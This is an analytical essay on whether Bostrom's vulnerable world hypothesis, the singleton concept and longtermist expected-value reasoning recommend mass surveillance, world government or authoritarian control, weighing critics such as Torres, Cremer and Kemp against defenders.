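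The paper's brief treatment of the harms of surveillance supports both readings. As Bostrom says, nobody can derive a recommendation from a paper that examines the risk of catastrophe in detail and only sketches the harms of surveillance. However, readers are likely to remember the destroyed cities more than the harms. "Already well known" is a fair reason to be brief with specialists, who know the history of secret police. It is a weaker reason when the intended readers include policymakers, who need to know how severe the harms would be as well as what they are.

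### The first page and the last sentence

The first page of Bostrom's paper in *Global Policy* has a box of four points titled "Policy Implications". In it he writes that technology policy should not assume that all progress is beneficial, and that people should use times of relative peace to build better ways of settling international disputes. He uses "should" only about these two things. On surveillance, he writes that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with technology that makes mass destruction easy, and that in some scenarios it would need the system before the technology is invented. The next point lists more targeted measures, such as licences and checks on laboratory staff.

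A careful reader will notice the difference between "should" and "would need", but the box contains none of the five disclaimers. Bostrom could have added a line there saying that he had reserved judgement. Without it, an official who read only the first page would find worldwide surveillance in a list of policy implications.

In his conclusions, Bostrom writes that anyone trying to protect civilisation might find it prudent to start with partial solutions, and he suggests tracking key biological materials, making suppliers check who their customers are, protecting whistleblowers and improving air filtration. He then points out that such measures cover only some scenarios and may work only for a time. He ends by saying that anyone in a position to influence policing or global governance on a large scale "should consider" that fundamental changes in these areas may be the only way to get general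 protection. The shorter version for general readers, which he wrote with van der Merwe, closes with nearly the same sentence, but uses "you" instead of "one".

Here Bostrom literally asks powerful people only to bear a possibility in mind, not to do anything. But he chose to end on the protection, when he could also have reminded them that the harms might outweigh it. "Nudge" seems the right word, because he wants people with influence to take the argument seriously and his ending favours one side.

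### Cremer and Kemp's reading

Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". In a footnote they anticipate the reply that he was only speculating about a hypothetical scenario. They answer that the discussion shows he is willing "to consider, and even justify" measures that people would normally find unconscionable. They mostly cite where he made the argument, which included a policy journal, a TED talk that had received over 2.5 million views, Sam Harris's podcast and an essay for the magazine Aeon. They conclude that he did not intend an "innocuous thought experiment".

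They are right about that, since someone who wanted only to clarify a concept would have had no reason to take it to this many audiences. But the choice of outlets shows only that Bostrom wanted people to consider the argument, not what he thought they should decide. An economist can publish an estimate of the tax rise needed to eliminate a national debt, and explain it on television, without favouring the rise.

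Cremer and Kemp's phrase "argues for the need for" is closer to Bostrom's words than his defenders allow, since he writes that civilisation "would need" such a system. But they describe its purpose only as mitigating "existential threats", whereas Bostrom says that surveillance would be needed for a *general* capacity that works against every sort of cheap mass destruction, and that narrower measures would give narrower protection. They call the system "a solution that some may find appealing and others appalling", but Bostrom's own practical advice starts with the narrower measures.

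In an online discussion of their paper, a commenter called this treatment of Bostrom very uncharitable. The commenter said that the paper made him appear to want draconian policing now, when he was reasoning from an assumption whose truth he leaves open, and that he discusses the dangers of surveillance at length. That discussion is the paragraph of six sentences, so "at length" overstates it. Someone replied that it didn't matter whether Bostrom was speculating or wanted to put the system in place, only how readers would perceive his work and who those readers were. They also repeated the points about the journal and the Aeon essay, mentioned that the argument had appeared as a book in German, and claimed that Bostrom had made "turnkey totalitarianism" the centrepiece of his public interviews.

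The commenter was not persuaded, and suggested that it would have been better to report Bostrom's hedges and then say that he took the dangers too lightly. That criticism is easier to defend than the one in the paper. The reply that Bostrom's intentions don't matter changes the complaint from the claim that he recommends surveillance to the claim that his work may lead others to favour it, which could be true even if all his hedges are sincere. Another participant wanted authors to choose between bold philosophical speculation and cautious policy advice, but that is a view about what scholars owe their readers and doesn't settle what Bostrom wrote.

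### What he told the public

Readers can check the claim about the interviews against the transcript of *How civilization could destroy itself*, in which Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed Bostrom on stage in Vancouver on 17 April 2019. The phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" doesn't occur in it. About 200 words of the long conversation are about watching everyone, and most of the rest is about the urn, the types of vulnerability and the other possible responses.

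Bostrom brought up the dangers twice. Just after describing the necklace, he said that there were "huge problems and risks" with it. When Anderson moved on to global governance, Bostrom returned to the subject to make sure he had a chance to stress the "massive risks" of both. Anderson then suggested that the moral of the evening was that people could not have unlimited technology without accepting some very uncomfortable things. Someone there to promote surveillance would have agreed, but Bostrom answered that carrying on without them was a tempting option that "might work", although it would leave civilisation exposed to a black ball.

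Bostrom also made remarks on stage that encourage the reading that he recommended surveillance. Asked whether our world is vulnerable, he said it was hard to say, but that there might well be various black balls in the urn, and "that's what it looks like". He said that if people solved the problems of policing and global governance, they could take every ball out of the urn and benefit greatly. He also joked that, "to make it go down better", one could call the necklace a freedom tag. In the paper he explains that the Orwellian name is meant to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system. In both cases he was mocking the pleasant names that governments give to unpleasant things, but a listener who missed the irony could take the joke as marketing advice.

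Bostrom's firmest proposal that evening was much smaller. Anderson suggested strict international rules on where synthetic biology research could take place, and Bostrom said "I totally agree". He thought that perhaps four or five places in the world should make DNA to order, and that laboratories should send them designs instead of owning the machines. This would restrict many biologists, but it would not require anyone to wear a camera.

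The subject had come up the month before on Sam Harris's podcast. The episode page for *Will We Destroy the Future?* (2019) lists "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'" as one of ten topics, along with the ethics of happiness and suffering, computer simulations and extraterrestrial life. The page presents turnkey totalitarianism as something the world might need, whereas in the paper Bostrom uses the phrase when he admits that a standby system would create a danger. The page doesn't show which of the two men put it that way, or what Bostrom said about it.

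Reporters simplified the TED talk almost immediately. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* has Bostrom suggesting "that we implement a system of mass government surveillance". On stage, he described what extremely effective policing would require, but did not suggest implementing it. Futurism was more accurate in writing that he seems to prefer constant surveillance to the end of civilisation, but most people would probably share that preference, and it is little guide to what anyone should do while civilisation still exists.

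When Cherwell asked Bostrom, he said the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and restated what general protection would require. The article places the talk in the previous week, so he must have said this in late April 2019, before *Global Policy* printed the paper that November and more than two years before Cremer and Kemp published their criticism. He was therefore not inventing a milder interpretation to answer them. He was right to include "exactly", because someone who offers a considerable reason for a policy does argue for it to some extent.

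### Which of the charges fits

The charge that Bostrom recommends mass surveillance for today's world fails because it conflicts with his repeated disclaimers, his explicit advice, and his answers to Anderson. A critic of his intentions can fairly say that he would accept compulsory surveillance in some extreme scenarios, and that he wants people in power to think about building the capacity for it.

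The charge that Bostrom's argument *implies* something about surveillance is much better supported. He says that general protection would require surveillance, and that this is already a reason to move towards it. Whether that reason is good depends on premises about technology and the alternatives, which close reading cannot establish.

Officials could certainly misuse the paper. Some of its sentences would suit them, such as the one about delinquent states, and the press coverage shows how quickly its qualifications get lost. But a loose summary in a student newspaper doesn't show that officials have used the paper to justify surveillance laws. The paper is also evidence only about Bostrom, not about whether people who share his outlook are disposed to accept drastic measures. He is more willing than most writers to think calmly about a totalitarian risk, and his readers may or may not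 have become more willing too.

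## Is a singleton a world government, and did anyone advocate one?

Bostrom thinks general protection would take both the surveillance necklace and governance strong enough to bind every state, which sounds to many people like world government. He uses a broader term, "singleton", which first appeared in his published work in 2002. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power, since it cannot tax anyone and any of five states can veto Security Council action against itself.

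### Forms with and without a ruler

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and both are governments in the ordinary sense. Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. The machine would rule, but it might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life.

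Other forms of singleton have no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same fundamental values, Bostrom would treat the values and everyone who held them as the "agency". A moral code that required its followers to favour one another could also spread until everyone followed it. Suppose that following the code leaves a person 10 units a year worse off, while favourable treatment from the whole world would leave them 50 better off. Joining then benefits a person once more than a fifth of the world has joined, and the benefit grows with each new member. This works only if followers can tell who is cheating, so even a singleton without a government might need a lot of monitoring.

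These cases stretch the definition, since it is hard to see how anyone could levy a tax through shared values. Bostrom includes them because they have the one property he thinks all singletons share, the ability to solve global coordination problems. In such problems, everyone would gain if all acted together, but each has a reason not to.

A world government also isn't necessarily a singleton. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies within reach. A federation whose members kept their own armies and could leave at will wouldn't be a singleton either, since it couldn't prevent threats to its supremacy.

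People who worry about existential risk don't always distinguish a singleton from a world government. *Singleton*, a post on a discussion forum, uses the word as a synonym for a single world government. Critics who do the same therefore share this usage with some of their opponents, but Bostrom uses the word differently.

### A concept, a forecast and a hope

Bostrom first claims that the concept of a singleton is useful, because a species that can solve global coordination problems may have a very different future from one that can't. A person could agree with this and still dread every singleton on the list.

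He also proposes the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and thinks it "more likely true than not". His main evidence is the long historical movement from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The trend is real, but it is weak evidence that a singleton will eventually form. Since 1945 the United Nations has grown from 51 member states to 193, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder.

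Third, Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. One reason he gives to favour a good one is that it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as preventing arms races, a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and the enrichment of one group with a decisive technological lead at everyone else's expense. He also warns of the danger of a bad singleton. When one state among many goes wrong, rivals can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and reformers can copy its neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Trying to create a singleton by force could also be disastrous.

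This is not advocacy of world government, but the forecast and the hope are more persuasive together than either is alone. Someone who expects a singleton to arise has a reason to help build a good one before somebody else builds a bad one. Bostrom comes close to saying this when he writes that a singleton created in advance could distribute benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever won a technological race.

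Two of his other works go further than the short note. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he worries that competition could favour beings who have given up much of what people value, such as play and art, because these use up resources. He argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits succeed. As in the argument for the necklace, he describes what a particular danger would require and leaves open how likely it is.

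Bostrom's most favourable passage about a singleton is in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a country with such a large technological lead that it could persuade other nations to disarm through brilliantly designed propaganda about global unity. If the country meant to benefit everybody, for instance by setting up a fair and representative world government, he doubts that there would be even a cogent moral objection to making its temporary advantage permanent. A fairly obvious objection is that people who cannot resist a propaganda campaign haven't consented to much, and their descendants would have no say at all. Bostrom then writes that whether a singleton is desirable depends on its nature and on what a world without one would be like. He is plainly sympathetic to some imaginable world governments, but he doesn't ask anyone to establish one.

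### Could a singleton be accountable?

The definition of a singleton doesn't require permanence. Bostrom says that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Still, an agency that can prevent any threat to its existence can presumably last indefinitely. A democratic singleton can therefore look like a contradiction, since voters are supposed to be able to remove a democratic government.

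The contradiction disappears if the "agency" is the constitutional order rather than the people in office. Bostrom allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what a singleton does. Voters could then dismiss a world president without threatening the world republic. Democracies already protect themselves in a similar way. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its democratic basis, and the United States fought a civil war to stop states from leaving.

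A president who refused to leave office would be harder to remove in a world republic than in an ordinary country, where workers can strike, soldiers can disobey, exiles can organise abroad and foreign governments can apply pressure. A world republic would have no other countries to turn to, and a security service able to detect every rebellion could also detect every strike committee. Strictly, the definition of a singleton covers this case, because a president who stays on illegally is an internal threat, and a true democratic singleton could stop him. But its constitution would have to restrain the people who run the surveillance as reliably as they can restrain everyone else, and no democracy has ever managed that. A democratic singleton is therefore possible in principle but could easily become undemocratic, and how long it might stay that way is a serious question in itself.

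*Singleton* treats the question as a comparison of risks and leaves open whether to "oppose or advocate" more global coordination. The post counts a world government as acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today, and a stable global tyranny as an existential risk. As an invented example, suppose a world government would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 4 per cent but bring an 8 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the world would be better off without the world government.

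The post also warns that showing an open world government would be safer than a secretive one doesn't show that either is safer than having none. One commenter questions whether a world government would reduce the danger at all, since wars between states might become civil wars, which governments have not solved either.

### The world government campaign of 1946

Some people openly advocated world government as a protection against catastrophe about seventy years before the word "longtermism" came into use. *One World or None*, a 1946 book of essays on the atomic bomb by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Leo Szilard and others, stated the choice in its title. Einstein had supported world government before the bomb existed, but the bomb made the idea more urgent and brought it more attention. In a passage from the same year, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that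 a world government "must be created". It would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision, under a constitution approved by governments, and it alone would control offensive weapons. Peter Thiel now uses material from the campaign for world government as a warning.

While the United States was the only nuclear power, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. He later became one of the best-known campaigners against those weapons.

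The American government tried a narrower scheme. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the international relations scholar Campbell Craig traces it to a State Department report named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They proposed international inspection and a gradual transfer of American atomic materials, facilities and know-how to a United Nations commission. The financier Bernard Baruch made the terms harsher before presenting them to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States would hand over nothing until inspection was complete, and no country could veto Security Council action against a violator. The Soviet Union already had a secret atomic project, and the Americans knew it, so accepting the plan would have exposed Stalin to punishment he couldn't block. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote.

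After the discovery of Soviet atomic spying, American leaders feared giving up the bomb only to find that Moscow had secretly built one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was too weak. Craig concludes that neither side would have disarmed for anything less than an authoritative world government, and that the United States would have accepted international control only if it ran the system itself.

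The Cold War ended most of the campaigning for world government, but the argument for it survived. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008) describes how the American political realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau decided around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. In 1947, Morgenthau had called a world state a potential "totalitarian monster". By 1960, by Craig's account, he saw tyranny as a problem for its designers to solve rather than a reason to reject the idea. He still didn't campaign for a world state, because he saw no way to achieve one during the Cold War except surrender or conquest.

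These people feared that cities would burn within their own lifetimes, and they thought rival states could not be trusted with the means to do it. They needed no theory about the value of distant generations, so the step from fearing catastrophe to advocating world government is not peculiar to longtermism. But this history only partly helps longtermism's defenders, because it also shows that frightened, intelligent people can take that step very quickly, and that one of them was willing to threaten war to achieve world government.

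### Kant's objection

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant warned that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range. Modern surveillance would make the collapse less likely, since a distant ruler could monitor every village, but it would leave subjects even less free.

Kant objected to a despotic world monarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his political ideal was a world republic of free and equal people, which he thought could not be achieved in existing conditions. People who quote him against every form of world government leave this out. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's worry applies to good governments as well. He thought that only a revolution could establish a European federation, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent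 for ages.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* extends the objection to elected world governments. People who suffered under their policies could not "vote with their feet", and voters who know too little about national politics would have even more trouble with world politics. Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies would help to some extent, because people could move between them, but they would still live under the same highest authority.

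### Deudney's world government without a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts much of the argument of 1946 but thinks that Einstein's generation pictured the wrong kind of government. Deudney (2016) says in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* that nuclear weapons leave the world facing either a catastrophic war or the replacement of anarchy with some authoritative world government. But the usual ways of forming a larger state are unavailable, because nuclear powers can destroy but hardly conquer one another, and there is no enemy outside the Earth to unite against.

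Deudney therefore proposes that states place increasingly binding restraints on each other, reduce their nuclear forces and slow down the procedures for using them. In his book *Bounding Power* he considers giving a global agency part of the launch codes, which it would release only when agreed conditions were met. Neither a president nor the agency could then start a nuclear war alone. Deudney calls this world government but denies that it is a world state, because no single body would stand above the rest with its own army. He thinks that a world state might kill its citizens with impunity, and that a government with no foreign enemies does not need the military machinery that makes states so dangerous.

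Craig doubts that the restraints could stay so mild. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so a system that reliably disarmed everyone would need strong powers to search for them and punish cheats. Russia and China would also ask who was in charge, as Stalin did in 1946, and Craig believes the answer would be the United States. He prefers a true world state that no single power dominates. But his point about mistrust is at least as strong an objection to that, since a government would have to trust a world state with far more than part of a launch code. He also judges Deudney's scheme by whether it would end the danger of nuclear war completely, but shared launch codes could be well worth having even if they only made such a war less likely.

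The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a political aversion to nuclear disarmament "or even balanced mutual restraint", and says that some states, including Russia, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel, feel too threatened to consider giving up their nuclear deterrence. Deudney once expected that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock the world into reform, but by 2016 he feared that it would lead to more arms racing and more nuclear attacks.

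If states adopted his restraints, they might create a singleton without creating a world state, depending on whether a powerful member could still break out. If none could, the arrangement would bind its members much as Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would, and his definition would probably cover it. If one could, the others would have reason to keep some weapons hidden, as Morgenthau expected.

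## Why do critics say longtermism licenses authoritarian control?

Longtermists also count people who might live millions of years from now, which the world government campaigners of 1946 did not. Émile Torres argues that the longtermists' way of counting leaves nobody alive today with any secure rights. In *Against longtermism*, Torres warned that putting humanity's supposed potential above everything else could make harm to actual people more likely. In a later essay for the New Statesman, Torres listed these harms as "preemptive violence, mass surveillance, thermonuclear war".

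Torres had studied utopian movements that became violent, and thinks longtermism has the same two ingredients: a vision of a future with almost unlimited value, and a belief that ends can justify means. The combination is much more dangerous than either alone, because a utopian who thinks killing is always wrong will stay peaceful, and someone who weighs only consequences will seldom conclude that an ordinary benefit justifies a massacre.

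### The arithmetic

The numbers come from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). Bostrom assumes that the value of a life doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists, and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He then estimates how many future lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, the total would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each. If most future minds run on computers, he estimates at least 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience, or 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length.

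Bostrom gives the larger estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He then asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>-20</sup>:

$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}\ \text{lives}$$

A billion lives is 10<sup>9</sup>, so this tiny reduction is worth 10<sup>21</sup> times as much as a billion lives. Bostrom writes "a hundred billion times", or 10<sup>11</sup>, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. His sum for Earth alone is right. In Current Affairs, Torres repeated the wrong multiple and also mistook the 10<sup>54</sup> years for 10<sup>54</sup> "conscious beings", which is a hundred times too many. Neither mistake affects the argument, but an error by a factor of ten billion could go uncorrected for eight years because nobody has any sense of what the right answer should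 look like.

Let $V$ be the value of the future, $\Delta p$ the amount by which a measure improves humanity's chance of reaching it, and $H$ the harm the measure does to people now. Someone who cares only about expected value will accept the measure whenever

$$\Delta p \times V > H.$$

If $V$ is 10<sup>50</sup> expected lives, killing a billion people would be worthwhile as long as it reduced existential risk by more than one in 10<sup>41</sup>. Nobody could measure such a change, or even tell whether the risk had gone up or down. The rights of living people would then depend on a guess, and whoever made the official guess would have enormous power. Citizens can eventually use statistics to challenge a minister's claim that a policy will save ten thousand lives, but they have no similar way to challenge a claim to have reduced existential risk by 10<sup>-20</sup>.

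This is the most serious version of Torres's charge, but the reasoning doesn't lead all the way to recommending authoritarian government. A huge $V$ magnifies harm to the future as much as benefit. If a surveillance system made a permanent tyranny more likely by even one in 10<sup>41</sup>, that could count against the system as heavily as a billion deaths. The arithmetic removes the ordinary protection that rights give people, but it doesn't show whether surveillance or free elections are better for the long-run future.

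The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism, worried about what would happen if politicians took such expected-value calculations literally. In his hypothetical example, which Torres calls excellent in *A Harmful Idea*, the CIA tells the American president that somebody in Germany is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Nobody knows who or where he is. Even on Bostrom's smallest estimate of future lives, 10<sup>16</sup>, the expected loss is ten billion lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. A president who acted on this calculation might decide to kill everyone in the country.

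A sensible longtermist would reply that a nuclear attack on Germany would itself increase the risk to humanity by far more than one in a million. That is almost certainly true, and the president shouldn't launch. But on this reasoning, killing the Germans is wrong only because of its bad side effects, and most people think the Germans have a stronger claim not to be killed.

Torres adds a case in which the person tortured threatens nobody's life. Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy is developing a technology that will prevent a million people from ever being born, also in a thousand years. If only total wellbeing matters, they do equal damage, so anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should be willing to torture Suzy. Torres thinks torturing Suzy would be wrong whether or not torturing Joey would be. A defender could refuse to torture either,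 but would still have to explain why Joey's act is worse. The natural explanation is that Joey has victims and Suzy doesn't, but Bostrom's assumption about possible people makes that explanation hard to give.

### Preemptive force in 2002

Torres also cites Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which recommends keeping a "last-resort readiness for preemptive action". Bostrom reasons that getting all states to agree is slow and often impossible, so a powerful country or coalition may have to violate another state's sovereignty by acting alone before any attack.

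Bostrom's example is a machine that can build almost anything atom by atom. Someone could use it to make tiny self-copying robots that would destroy the biosphere, and making the robots is much easier than defending against them. Plans for the robots may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have the machine. Bostrom concludes that the only option is to stop the machine from spreading until defences are in place. States would agree to temporary limits on its use and to thorough monitoring. This coalition would first try to persuade any state that refused, and if that failed, it would use or threaten force.

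In that case, Bostrom writes, the need to save humankind overrides "whatever moral prohibition there normally is against violating national sovereignty", and acting is "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He would treat a state's decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation as an act of aggression, even if the state had attacked nobody. But he says the intervention should be no greater than necessary, and that it may be right to compensate the people of the offending country. He also wants the public to accept the reasoning in advance, because democracies find it hard to act decisively before they have seen what is at stake.

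This is much closer to a recommendation than anything he wrote about the surveillance necklace in 2019. He reserves force for an extreme scenario, but he recommends preparing now to use it. The forecast is the weak point, because the coalition making the case for war would also decide whether the technology was deadly, whether a defence would arrive in time and whether persuasion had failed. The passage gives strong states a reason to overrule weak ones based on a prediction that the weak ones may be unable to check. It does not defend authoritarian rule at home, since a democracy could bomb a foreign laboratory and remain a democracy.

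Critics have paid less attention to the next few pages, where Bostrom lists surveillance among the technologies that could reduce many risks, partly by making necessary regulation easier to enforce. He sees a strong prima facie case for pursuing these technologies "as vigorously as possible". He admits in a note that dictators could misuse surveillance, but thinks it "very worth promoting" on balance. He wants the two-way transparency advocated by the writer David Brin, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them, a condition few dictators would accept. So Bostrom did once recommend developing surveillance technology, though he didn't propose that the state monitor everyone. In 2019 he declined to make the same judgement about stronger surveillance.

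Torres says that Bostrom endorses preemptive war to ensure that "we create a posthuman civilization". Bostrom's stated reason is to prevent the destruction of humankind, and in his example robots would kill everyone alive. A government that cared nothing for future generations could also conclude that preemptive war was justified, much as Russell did about Soviet atomic weapons.

### Balwit's reply and the side-constraints

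Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote the best-known reply to Torres. Torres called her job there a conflict of interest and reprinted much of the reply with comments between the paragraphs. Balwit complained that Torres quoted selectively. Torres had quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", but had left out the sentence's opening words, "for standard utilitarians". Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom sets out, not Bostrom himself.

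That is a fair answer, but it narrows the charge, since a longtermist who isn't a utilitarian can say the charge doesn't apply to them. Bostrom also says he is using a simplified version of one class of moral theories. He calls the rule of minimising existential risk "at best" a rule of thumb, because "there clearly are moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe", and he offers it as advice on where people should direct their altruism. Someone can follow that advice when giving to charity and still believe that the police need a warrant. But he doesn't say there how much weight the other moral ends carry, which is what someone worried about their rights would most want to know.

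Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, concedes that longtermists often stress their uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, but says they still lean towards consequentialism, the view that right actions are those with the best outcomes. This uncertainty would protect rights only if longtermists didn't resolve it by multiplying a theory's probability by the number of lives at stake. If someone gives consequentialism a one-in-ten chance of being true and multiplies that by 10<sup>50</sup> lives, the theories that share the other nine-tenths will hardly affect the result.

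Some longtermists have written about this problem, which they call fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates every decision. Several of them treat it as a serious objection to relying on expected value alone. Others accept side-constraints, which are rules that forbid certain acts even when the acts would have better results. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply one of their main arguments about what people ought to do only to decisions in which no serious side-constraint is at stake, such as choosing between two charities. That argument doesn't support the surveillance necklace, because forcing everybody to wear a camera does involve a serious side-constraint.

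In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, another philosopher at Bostrom's institute, tells readers never to give in to the temptation to do whatever it takes. One of his reasons is that a single person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause. The advice is good and would restrain most people, but this reason wouldn't restrain a government that was confident of keeping its actions secret.

Critics also doubt that longtermists can explain the basis for their moral constraints. In *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, the editor Nathan J. Robinson and Torres discuss MacAskill's argument that it can be right to work for a harmful company and give away the salary, since somebody less generous would otherwise take the job. The same reasoning seems to favour becoming a concentration camp guard to keep a sadist out of the post. MacAskill answers that some jobs are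 so immoral that nobody should do them, but Robinson and Torres see no good reason for drawing the line where he does. He does draw one, however, and people commonly defend moral limits that they can't fully explain.

The longest dispute between Balwit and Torres concerns a passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries produce more innovation. Balwit replies that Beckstead values both lives equally in themselves, that other things are not equal because donations go further in poor countries, and that he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on a student income. Torres praises the donations but says that a theory with this implication has gone wrong, even if nobody acts on it. UMBAU's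 *Philosophy Against the Present* also says Beckstead's claim could justify "cruel political decisions".

The passage is weak evidence about authoritarianism, because Beckstead was writing about whom to help, not whom to coerce. But it shows how equal treatment could become insecure. If a person's claim to help depends on their usefulness to the distant future, someone could argue that their claim to a vote does too.

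### Who holds these views?

Haydn Belfield concedes in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that many criticisms of Bostrom are right, but argues that newer versions of longtermism, such as those of Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, escape them. The newer versions still rely on the same kind of arithmetic, however. As Torres points out, Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if only 10<sup>14</sup> lives are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. If the newer versions are safer, it is because they add constraints.

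Asterisk objects more broadly to the label TESCREAL, an acronym Torres uses for a family of movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the magazine, Torres treats everyone who believes one of these ideas as believing them all, when an effective altruist may well worry about artificial intelligence without being a transhumanist. This is a serious fault when the question is authoritarian control, because people under the label disagree about state power, and a shared hope of reaching the stars can't explain that disagreement. Marc Andreessen, an investor who hopes for a future of technological abundance, opposes most regulation of AI, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could kill everyone, wants governments to stop its development by force if necessary.

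As evidence of how longtermists treat dissent, Torres also reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects after Torres published a short critique, and says that longtermists had pressured them. If so, longtermists were misusing their influence in a small field that depends heavily on their money. But this is weak evidence about whether they would want the state to watch everyone, and so are the vegetarianism and gifts to charity that defenders mention in reply.

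### Taking longtermism out of the argument

The vulnerable world hypothesis depends little on longtermism, because almost all of the argument remains when every reference to future generations is removed. Bostrom's threshold for devastation falls far short of extinction, and the apocalyptic residual, the easy bomb and the failure of deterrence all endanger people now alive.

Longtermism may even weaken the case for mass surveillance. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could recover would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit points out that in the next sentence Bostrom says we should perhaps regard both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". But someone who did take the remark as a guide to policy would have little reason to put cameras on eight billion people to prevent a recoverable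 collapse, unless the collapse also made extinction more likely. Critics often quote the remark and the necklace together as signs of one outlook, but the remark, read this way, counts against the necklace.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reached a similar conclusion about privacy in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), seven years before Bostrom's paper appeared. They argue that people evolved in small groups and care mainly about those close to them and about the near future, while modern technology lets a few individuals do enormous damage. They are best known for proposing that biomedical research should look for ways to improve people's moral dispositions, but they also think that liberal democracies should accept more surveillance to prevent terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. They deny that people have a moral right to privacy, so they don't need a vast number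 of future lives to outweigh it. They do worry about the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth, but their argument about terrorists and privacy doesn't depend on that concern.

One of Torres's examples from the debate about AI is similar. Torres reports that Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for military strikes on data centres to stop the development of advanced AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky said he feared that such an AI would kill everyone on Earth, including children already alive. Neither the fear nor the remedy depends on valuing people who don't yet exist, though a reader may find the fear exaggerated or the remedy reckless.

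### What longtermism adds

Longtermism changes how much evidence a drastic measure needs. Suppose a citizen judges that compulsory surveillance would be as bad as 12 million deaths. If she counts only living people, and the danger is a disaster that would kill 1.2 billion of them, she should accept surveillance only if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. If she counts 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, and the danger is extinction, a reduction of little more than one in a billion is enough. Experts might, with difficulty, produce some evidence for a reduction of one percentage point. They could never produce any for one in a billion, so she would have to accept that claim on trust.

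Many people who believe in rights think that rights give way when enough lives are at stake. If possible future people count towards "enough", any threat to humanity's survival, however unlikely, could justify overriding them. One remark by Yudkowsky does seem to rely on the distant future in this way. According to the New Statesman, he said that nearly everyone on Earth should be "allowed to die" if humanity might still reach "the stars someday".

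Longtermism can also widen the range of outcomes considered disasters. Bostrom counts even a contented world that has permanently given up new technology as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cared only about the people living in that world would leave them alone, but someone who accepted Bostrom's classification and believed that preventing an existential catastrophe can justify force would have a reason to interfere. Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion, and many longtermists say they want future generations to choose for themselves, though these longtermists would need to give that choice substantial weight against 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

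Luke Kemp, who with Cremer had accused Bostrom of justifying extreme surveillance, has since developed an objection that longtermists can't answer by adding a constraint. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse, he argues that inequality and rule by domination make societies fragile, and he favours much more democratic control. If he is right, concentrating power to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely, and even a longtermist who gave rights no weight would have to oppose it.

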